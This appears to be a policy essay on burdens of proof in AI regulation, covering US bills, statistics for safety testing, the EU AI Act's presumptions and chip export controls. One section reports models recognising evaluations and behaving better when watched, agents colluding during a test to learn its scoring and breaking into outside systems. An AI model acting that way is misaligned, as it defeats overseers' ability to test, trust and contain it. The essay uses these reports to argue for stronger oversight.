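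The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would split the burden of proof between developers and the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A developer that has to show its model meets the standards bears the burden of proof on the dangers they cover. The government bears it for dangers the standards miss, because the Secretary would need grounds for thinking the model too dangerous.

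The sponsors' descriptions place the burden of proof on both companies and the government. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which someone in government would have to identify. This difference matters less here than it would elsewhere, because evaluators inside the company can get evidence much more cheaply than an outside regulator, so the draft lowers what Hay and Spier would call the government's cost of proof.

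Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act places the lightest burden on developers. It also relies on independent verification organisations, but Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The version that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives some idea of how such a scheme works. Each of the largest developers would have a framework for reducing catastrophic risk, and a licensed verifier would assess whether the framework was adequate if properly followed. The July version defined acceptable mitigation by weighing benefits against risk. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised that version for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law.

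That version required developers to provide evidence by publishing a report on each new model's capabilities and risks no later than its deployment. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. But according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary had to justify any emergency order. If the revision keeps that rule, the government will still have to make the case against releasing a particular model, even though the developer will have to submit to examination.

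| Bill | Who examines the model | If its safety remains unclear | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | It stays unreleased | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | It depends on whether the government's standards cover the danger | The developer on the standards, the government on other dangers |
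| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer can probably release it unless the government intervenes | Mostly the government |

Of the three proposals, only the MONITOR Act clearly presumes a model unsafe. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest even without a clear presumption, partly because it would let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

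The SAFE draft is weaker because of its delayed start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, and until then the government would have to act first in every case.

A presumption also requires someone competent to judge the rebuttal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier policy blueprint, warned that a pre-release check would be only as binding as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, allowed. An overstretched agency will either delay safe models or let unsafe ones through, depending on which outcome the law makes the default. The institute suggested that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems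 right on independence at least, since an assessor with only five possible customers would depend heavily on keeping each one.

### Proof or evidence

People working on AI safety argued over the burden of proof on an online forum in 2023, when testing models for dangerous abilities was still new. In the opening post, the writer objected that some evaluators treated a model as safe if their tests found nothing wrong. Under that approach, a small outside team has to find the danger, and any danger it misses counts in the developer's favour. The writer wanted developers to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that their models were safe, and a government or government-approved body to review the evidence, much as the FDA reviews drugs.

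One critic replied that requiring proof of safety would in practice ban AI development. The critic argued that such a requirement makes sense when engineers already know that some designs are safe and the authorities want to make sure companies use them. But nobody knew what a proof of safety for an advanced model would look like, the critic said, so no developer could supply one. The original poster conceded that there were no concrete answers yet about what evidence would be enough, but thought developers should err on the side of caution until there were.

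Another participant agreed that the burden should fall on developers but preferred to call it a "burden of evidence". This person expected that in practice a developer would report having spent a certain amount of effort trying to make the model misbehave and having found no problems.

This reply avoids the ban, but it may weaken the presumption too much. If any serious effort at testing is enough, the developer has only a burden of production, and the presumption disappears once the developer submits a report. A better reading keeps the burden of persuasion on the developer and replaces "safe" with a claim that evidence can support, such as that the agent will take a specified harmful action less than once in 10,000 tasks. The regulator would also have to set the confidence level it requires. Whether the rule amounts to a ban then depends on these two figures. A limit of zero would amount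 to a ban, because no finite number of tests can show that something never happens.

The participants also disagreed about the FDA as a model. Critics have long accused it of keeping good medicines from patients, and one participant preferred the example of aviation, whose regulators have a better reputation. Another answered that aviation is an easier case because excessive caution there mostly costs money, whereas delaying a medicine can lead to deaths. AI regulators will probably face the same problem as drug regulators, at least for systems that could do a lot of good. Another worry was that strict rules might hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one overtake it. A national law would not remove that risk where the competitors are abroad.

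### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs, where a run is one complete task and a failure is an action the regulator has defined in advance. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so after *n* runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing at that confidence level that an agent meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

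The requirement grows if the agent fails even once, because the same calculation with one failure gives a bound of about 4.7/*n*.

| Limit on the failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

If a task takes an hour, 30,000 runs would take one copy of an agent nearly three and a half years, but a thousand copies could finish in 30 hours. The first three rows are therefore feasible for tasks that a computer can set and mark. They are much harder for tasks that need human experts or a laboratory, and the last row is infeasible for most of those.

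The 95 per cent figure means that an agent whose failure rate is at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a worse agent would have a smaller chance. The probability that an agent that passed is within the limit also depends on how common unsafe agents were among those tested, as in the earlier example of 1,000 systems.

Requiring a perfect record also rejects many agents that meet the limit. An agent that fails once in 20,000 runs fails half as often as the rule allows, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Even an agent that fails a tenth as often as the rule allows has only about a 74 per cent chance. Developers will therefore ask to retest their agents, often with good reason.

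Allowing repeated attempts can make a test much less effective at screening out unsafe agents. If an unsafe agent passes 5 per cent of the time, its chance of failing ten independent attempts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so it has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 systems were unsafe and 10 of those passed. With ten attempts each, about 80 of the unsafe systems and almost all the safe ones would pass at least once. About 9 per cent of the approved systems would then be unsafe, up from 1.3 per cent.

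A regulator can allow for repeated attempts by making each one harder to pass. To keep an unsafe agent's overall chance of passing at 5 per cent over ten attempts, its chance on each attempt should be only about 0.5 per cent, which raises the requirement from 30,000 clean runs to about 53,000. The regulator also has to know about every attempt. A developer could rehearse privately on the same test, train ten versions of an agent and submit the one that happened to pass, or keep adding runs after a failure until the average looked acceptable. The developer should therefore have to register each test before running it and report every result, including those from abandoned versions. If it has actually fixed a fault between attempts, it can explain what changed and start a new count for the new version, using new tasks.

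### Why real use is different

The 3/*n* rule assumes that runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do after release. Both assumptions can easily be false. A tester may reach 30,000 runs by repeating 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the scenario largely determines whether the agent fails, the test contains closer to 300 independent observations than 30,000, and the bound is about 1 in 100.

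The test tasks may also not match how the agent is used. Customers will give it work that nobody thought to test and connect it to unfamiliar software, and they may leave it running far longer than any test did. Attackers are a worse problem because they look for failures on purpose. An instruction that makes an agent misbehave might turn up once in ten million ordinary tasks, so 30,000 random test runs would almost certainly miss it, but a criminal who finds it can use it in every attack.

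Even when the assumptions hold, an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks and performs a million tasks a day will fail about 100 times a day. A limit on the failure rate per task is useful only if the regulator also has some idea of how many tasks the agent will perform and how bad each failure could be.

A developer should declare the assumptions behind its test result: which tasks the test represents, what tools and permissions the agent had, how many copies ran together, what counted as a failure and which other safeguards were switched on. The declaration lets a regulator challenge weak assumptions directly. It also limits the approval to what was tested, so a test on reading email does not rebut the presumption that the agent is unsafe to send money.

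The assumption that an agent behaves in tests as it does elsewhere is especially hard to check. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took covert actions less often when they were aware of being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

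More test runs won't help if an unsafe agent recognises every test and behaves well in it, because it is then as likely to pass as a safe one. Passing leaves the odds that the agent is unsafe unchanged, so it gives no reason to drop the presumption. Few agents are likely to be that consistent, but a regulator cannot assume that agents rarely recognise tests.

The 2026 incidents exposed failures in the tests themselves. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Runs are not independent if agents can exchange information,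 and a score means little if agents may have found out how to obtain it.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests after being told they were in a simulation, and that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A developer can therefore misstate the conditions of a test without knowing it, and an agent that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation could also do so after release.

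These findings are a reason to treat a test as one part of a rebuttal. In the 2023 debate, one participant cited an argument that checking a finished model for deception may be harder than training it not to deceive, because the checker faces a capable opponent. If the law accepted only behavioural tests, developers might work on passing them and neglect better methods. The writer of the opening post agreed that regulators should also accept evidence about how a model was trained. A safety case can include that evidence, along with evidence from monitoring the agent in use. Independent monitors inside AI companies could provide evidence that no single test would produce. Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) calls them one of the most promising proposals.

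### When the presumption should return

An approval rests on evidence about a particular agent under particular conditions, so the presumption that the agent is unsafe should return when either changes enough to make that evidence unreliable. The declared assumptions can serve as a checklist for such changes. If the developer tested the agent without access to bank accounts, giving it that access should bring the presumption back for payments, even if the underlying model is the same. The agent could still do everything already approved while the developer tested the new function. Rules written only for models would miss this kind of change, because they don't cover what the agent can access.

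Retraining is a harder case because developers update their models constantly, sometimes to fix a safety fault. If every small update required another 30,000 runs, developers would put off useful repairs. But if the developer decided what counted as a large change, it could split one into many small ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, so the rule's reach depends heavily on how that term is defined. If changes were counted cumulatively since the last full test, splitting them would not avoid a new test. Anthropic's earlier rule on when to reassess a model worked similarly. An urgent repair could be released after a short test, with the full test soon afterwards.

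The response to an incident should depend on how many real tasks the agent has done. One failure in 100,000 tasks is consistent with a limit of one failure per 10,000, which would allow about ten. One failure in the first 100 tasks is much more worrying, since an agent within the limit would have at most a 1 per cent chance of failing that early. If the developer claimed that its safeguards made a particular kind of failure impossible, a single case refutes the claim.

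Regulators should also count near misses. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July commentary, three of the incident-reporting triggers in that month's FRONTIER Act did not require any harm. An agent that escapes its test environment without doing damage has still disproved the assumption that the environment would contain it.

Once an agent is released, customers may depend on it, so suspending it disrupts them more than delaying its release would have. Often the developer can limit the suspension to the new tool or go back to the last approved version. Going back will not help if the incident reveals a fault that the old version shares. In that case the law has to specify whether the agent stops until the developer explains the failure or runs until the government proves that it is dangerous. An emergency power like the one in the July FRONTIER Act takes the second approach, because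 the Secretary has to justify the order. If the presumption that the agent is unsafe returned automatically, the developer would have to justify switching it back on.

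## How the EU AI Act presumes risk from training compute or intended use

The federal bills are still proposals, but the EU AI Act is already law. It entered into force in August 2024, and an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus revised it in July 2026. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, is risky if training it took enough computation. It also presumes that an AI system is risky if its maker intends it for certain sensitive uses. The product can still go on the market, but its provider (whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name) takes on extra duties unless it rebuts the presumption. The provider of a model has to convince the European Commission, the EU's executive, while the provider of a system decides for itself whether the presumption is rebutted.

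### The line at 10²⁵ operations

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

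High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that has them is classed as having systemic risk, meaning roughly that it could cause large-scale harm to public health, security or society. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, counts all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider estimate the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually achieved, or from the model's architecture, as in the rule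 of thumb above. The provider reports the result to two significant figures and explains its method. The trigger therefore depends on the provider's own estimate, although a provider that exceeds the threshold without telling the Commission risks a fine.

### From notification to decision

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their computation before the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. A notification may therefore be due before the model exists. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its total computation.

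The provider can send a rebuttal with its notification. The rebuttal must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The simplest argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission wants this supported by benchmark results, or by forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to the model's capability, such as its size, training data, techniques and expected use of tools. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold.

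A provider could instead concede that its model has the capabilities but deny that it poses the risk. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, however, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing and reducing. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, a provider can rebut this presumption with an inability argument but not with a control argument. The extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent would not have exempted either from the Act's duties. Excluding safeguards as grounds seems right, since the rule's main consequence is a duty to maintain them.

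The Commission then decides whether to accept the rebuttal and gives reasons either way. Before rejecting it, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. Delay therefore leaves the presumption in place, whereas under the American drug law of 1938 a drug was approved if the regulator did not respond.

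The strength of the evidence required is less clear. Under Article 52, the Commission must reject the arguments if they lack substance and the provider could not demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, which sounds like a burden of persuasion. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the provider the burden of "adducing evidence" and asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a test also used in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. A provider could call the presumption into question without disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that a close case will go against the provider. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

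The duties end when the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the rebuttal. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if they do or if the provider's information was misleading. A separate reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission itself designated as risky. Their providers can request reassessment, with new and detailed reasons, at the earliest six months after designation, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose rebuttal failed.

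Outsiders may never learn whether a provider has tried to rebut the presumption. The Commission has to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but Article 52 does not require it to publish the arguments it receives or its rulings on them, so the only public sign of a successful rebuttal might be the model's absence from the list. Some indirect evidence suggests that large developers have accepted the classification. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed its code of practice and are using it to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer of a frontier model would in any case struggle to argue that its model is not among the most advanced.

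### When someone else modifies the model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. The Commission counts anything the original provider does after the main training run as part of the same model. As a general guide, another company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose the original model took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train and has high-impact capabilities. The limit is a third of that, or 8 × 10²⁴. A company that adapts the model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations stays below the limit and takes on none of the provider's duties. If it used 9 × 10²⁴, it would become the provider of a model presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It would then have two weeks to notify the Commission and could include its own rebuttal.

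The modifier may not know how much computation the original model took, since many developers keep the figure secret. If it cannot reasonably estimate the figure, and the original has systemic risk, the Commission uses a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as the limit instead. The company using 5 × 10²⁴ operations would then be over the limit only because it lacked the original's figure. Ayres and Gertner might call this a penalty default, but it puts pressure on the wrong party, since the original developer has the figure and loses little by withholding it.

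The larger problem is that a modification can change a model substantially with very little computation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions, each with worked reasoning generated by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The original model had solved 8 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and the modified model solved 15. Alibaba's reported figures imply that training the original took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the one-third limit would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Even at full speed, the 16 chips could have done only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in 26 minutes, less than a forty-thousandth of the limit.

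The test had only thirty problems, and better mathematics is not in itself dangerous. But fine-tuning can also, with little computation, undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The one-third rule spares thousands of small companies from duties meant for frontier developers, which is a reasonable aim. But it measures how much computation went into a change, which is a poor indicator of how the change affects risk.

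### How well training compute predicts capability

The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capability. It uses compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily as a single number, even before training, when no one can yet test the model. Compute is therefore easy to establish, as a good trigger should be. But a trigger must also have a rational connection with the presumed fact, and that connection has weakened in several ways.

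Developers have learned to get more capability from the same computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model with 37 billion parameters active at a time on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Further training, which took comparatively little computation, turned V3 into R1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company found that R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did not start until August 2025, seven months after R1's release, but the presumption would not have covered R1 even though it was close to the frontier in mathematics and coding. Above the threshold, too, more compute does not always mean more capability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute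 than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, weakens the link further. The small model acquires some of the large model's abilities without repeating its training. DeepSeek tried two ways of teaching a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. The model scored 47 per cent on the competition problems after learning by trial and reward, and 72.6 per cent after learning from about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The computation used to write such examples counts towards the small model's total, but the recital doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the model that wrote them. The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle may close this gap when a provider distils its own model, since later development belongs to the same model, but not when it distils another company's.

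The count of training operations excludes computation used while a model is running. A model that reasons for longer before answering often does better with no change to its parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, which raised the number of problems it solved from 15 to 17. The gain was modest, but the user or deployer decides how much computation to use, often long after the provider has filed its estimate. A model can also gain abilities after release when someone connects it to new tools, and a count of training operations cannot include those either.

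All this evidence comes from 2025, and most of it from mathematics and coding benchmarks, where answers are easy to check. It does not show that a small model can match a large one in broad knowledge or in the skills needed for a biological attack. Training compute is probably still a good guide to which models to examine first, but it is a poor basis for assuming that every model below the threshold is safe.

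The threshold can also be too strict. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and they cannot all be among the most advanced. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, a model trained with a given amount of computation becomes less likely to qualify. The provider of a model just over the threshold should therefore find the presumption easier to rebut each year, even though the model is no less dangerous and can still help someone make a weapon if it could before.

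Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the compute threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change by objecting. As of the consolidated text of July 2026, the Commission had not adjusted it. It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, so that it covers models like R1, while the growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise it, so that it covers only the most advanced models. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the test, which seems more promising than searching for a better threshold.

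### Designating a model below the line

The Act also covers capable models trained with little compute by allowing the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under these criteria, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

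This covers the gap in principle, but it shifts the burden of producing evidence from the provider, who bears it above the compute threshold, to the Commission. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to notice the model, gather the evidence and justify a decision. The provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it, which may be too late to control copies of a model that anyone can download.

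The Commission has made its own task harder by reading the duty to notify narrowly. Article 52 requires providers to notify it of any model with high-impact capabilities and does not mention compute. In footnotes to its guidelines, however, the Commission takes the view that only the compute threshold and the one-third rule for modified models trigger that duty until it adopts further criteria. A provider relying on this reading need not report a small model, even if it knows the model rivals the best. The provider already has the benchmark results, and under Hay and Spier's formula it would usually be the cheaper source of evidence.

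Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their global turnover. It plans to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those discussions fail. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and they have plenty of other work. By October, incidents at AI laboratories had given the rules their first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission may well give supervising models above the compute threshold priority over watching for capable models below it.

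### Systems on the high-risk list

The Act's other presumption concerns AI systems, the finished products built on models. One of its annexes lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit, policing and migration. Under Article 6, a system intended for a listed use counts as high-risk and has to meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The rule works as a presumption, although the Act does not use the word "presume" here, because the provider can avoid this classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

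To do so, the provider must show that at least one of four conditions applies. The examples below are mostly adapted from the Act's recitals.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| It improves the result of work a person has already finished | Polishing the wording of a completed report |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging grades that do not fit a teacher's usual pattern |
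| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Translating documents before an official reads them |

None of the conditions exempts a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, health or behaviour. If such a system's use is on the list, it is always high-risk, and the provider cannot rebut the presumption. A tool that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify for an exception, but one that scores applicants from their career histories would not, however carefully its provider had tested it.

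The presumption of high risk depends on the purpose the provider declares in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, so a provider could try to avoid it through careful wording. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid the presumption if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. If a provider offers a system for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended.

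The Commission takes a similarly strict view of the exceptions. A provider cannot qualify for one just by requiring a person to be involved or by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If several components together influence a decision about someone, the Commission would assess them as one system, including when they are AI agents that work together. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) concludes that the conditions should be read narrowly. These are sensible defences against gaming, but the provider is the first to apply them, and the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form.

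### Rebuttal without a judge

A provider that claims an exception must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in a public EU database. It needs no approval and has to show the assessment to an authority only on request. The high-risk duties do not apply unless an authority later disagrees with the assessment.

| | Large models | Systems on the high-risk list |
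|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ training operations | A listed intended use |
| Presumed fact | High-impact capabilities | Significant risk to health, safety or rights |
| Who first judges the rebuttal | The Commission | The provider |
| Duties before an official decision | They apply | They do not apply |
| What the public can see | A list of systemic-risk models | A short database entry |

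Once the provider has written its assessment, the burden in practice returns to the regulator. Like Thayer's presumption, this one can vanish as soon as the provider responds to it, but here no judge checks whether the response counts as evidence. A national authority needs sufficient reason to suspect a mistake before it evaluates the system. It can then order the provider to comply, and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office takes over most of this work when the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

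There is a good argument for letting providers assess their own systems. Few companies train models above 10²⁵ operations, but many sell software for schools, employers and banks. If officials had to approve every claim that a document-sorting tool is harmless, safe products would wait a long time for little benefit. Self-assessment avoids that delay, but officials still need a way to pick out doubtful claims for inspection, which the database was supposed to provide.

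The Omnibus made the database less useful. The Commission had proposed ending registration for these systems. Lawmakers kept it, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) no longer requires providers to summarise why their system is not high-risk or to list the member states where it is available. They must still describe its intended purpose and name the condition they rely on. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by digital-rights and other campaign groups, argues that the cuts make it harder for regulators, researchers and the people affected to check providers' decisions.

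Lawmakers said the change would cut costs without weakening protection, because authorities can still request the full assessment. The saving seems small, since providers have to write the assessment anyway and summarising it takes perhaps an hour. But authorities now have to request the file before they can judge how careful a provider's argument is, and national regulators can't tell from the public entry whether the system is on sale in their country.

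The Omnibus postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so none of this will be tested in practice for some time. The rules generally won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. EDRi points out that this rewards companies for launching early. A company that does so doesn't need to claim an exception, and may never write down why it thinks its system is safe.

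## Presumptions in US export controls on AI chips

American export controls on AI chips date from October 2022 and aim to keep the most powerful chips from China and other countries where the US government fears their military use. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a large model estimates its own training compute, but the export controls cannot rely on self-reporting to the same degree because some buyers want chips that the rules deny them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, uses presumptions at two stages. When a factory wants to ship an advanced chip, the bureau presumes that the chip is controlled. When someone applies for a licence to export a controlled chip to China, the bureau usually presumes that it should refuse.

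### Customers who understate a chip's performance

Most companies that design chips send their designs to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for others. The foundry or a separate packaging company then mounts the finished piece of silicon, called a die, in a casing, sometimes together with other dies and memory. Whether the result is a controlled chip depends mainly on its "total processing performance". This is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, which puts it in the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a. A score of 1,600 is enough if the chip's performance is high relative to its area.

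The designer knows this score, but the foundry may not. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) introduced the foundry presumption, it explained that a contract can forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. A designer that wants a controlled chip made can therefore give the foundry a lower score.

In October 2023 the bureau introduced a warning sign for foundries. If a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory mounted close to the processor), the foundry had to investigate before shipping it, whatever the customer claimed. The bureau later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, which the warning sign did not cover, could also reach the controlled level of performance. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and hire another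 company to package it into a more powerful product.

The best-known case came to light in October 2024, when Reuters reported that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. A chip that Sophgo had ordered matched one inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under heavy US restrictions. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the bureau added it to a list of restricted companies in January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites the diversion of TSMC's chips to Huawei as an example of how Chinese firms use shell companies and intermediary designers to evade the controls.

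### Presuming that an advanced chip is controlled

The bureau responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which companies had to follow from 31 January 2025. The rule presumes that a logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) belongs in category 3A090.a and is meant for data centres if a foundry makes it with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. Many ordinary products meet that description, including the processors in recent phones. The presumption about data centres matters because a chip meant for other purposes falls outside the category if it scores below 4,800.

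The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, and they cannot rebut it by repeating what a customer told them. They need an attestation, a signed statement of fact that someone else may rely on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three ways to rebut the presumption.

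| Route | Who attests | What the attestation must show |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | An approved or authorised chip designer | Performance below the limits for category 3A090.a |
| Foundry's count | The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo | A transistor count below the limit |
| Packaging company's count | An approved packaging company that packages the chip | A transistor count below the limit |

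The limit is 30 billion transistors for the finished package, counting every die in it. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit returns to 30 billion that year. The February 2025 version has another apparent error, in a paragraph that tells foundries to presume a chip is controlled if its count is "below" the limit. The bureau's explanation of the rule uses "exceeding", which is the only reading that makes sense.

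Approved designers have passed a government review. The bureau started with a list of 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and a separate list of 24 approved packaging companies. An interagency committee decides on additions after reviewing a company's compliance record, its trade in chips and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or a parent in China cannot join, because the bureau thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

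Authorised designers are a temporary class for companies that have not been through this review. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries that mostly cooperate with the US on export controls, and they must not have a parent company in China. They must also agree to let the foundry report on them every quarter. The foundry completes a vetting form for each designer, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight-forwarding firm or whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

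Suppose that in early 2026 a small designer in Singapore, neither approved nor authorised, orders a networking chip from a foundry in Taiwan. The foundry uses a modern process, so the presumption applies regardless of what the chip does. The foundry calculates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the maximum number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. For a die of 200 square millimetres and a maximum of 130 million transistors per square millimetre, the count is 26 billion. The foundry packages the chip in Taiwan, attests to the count and ships the order without a licence.

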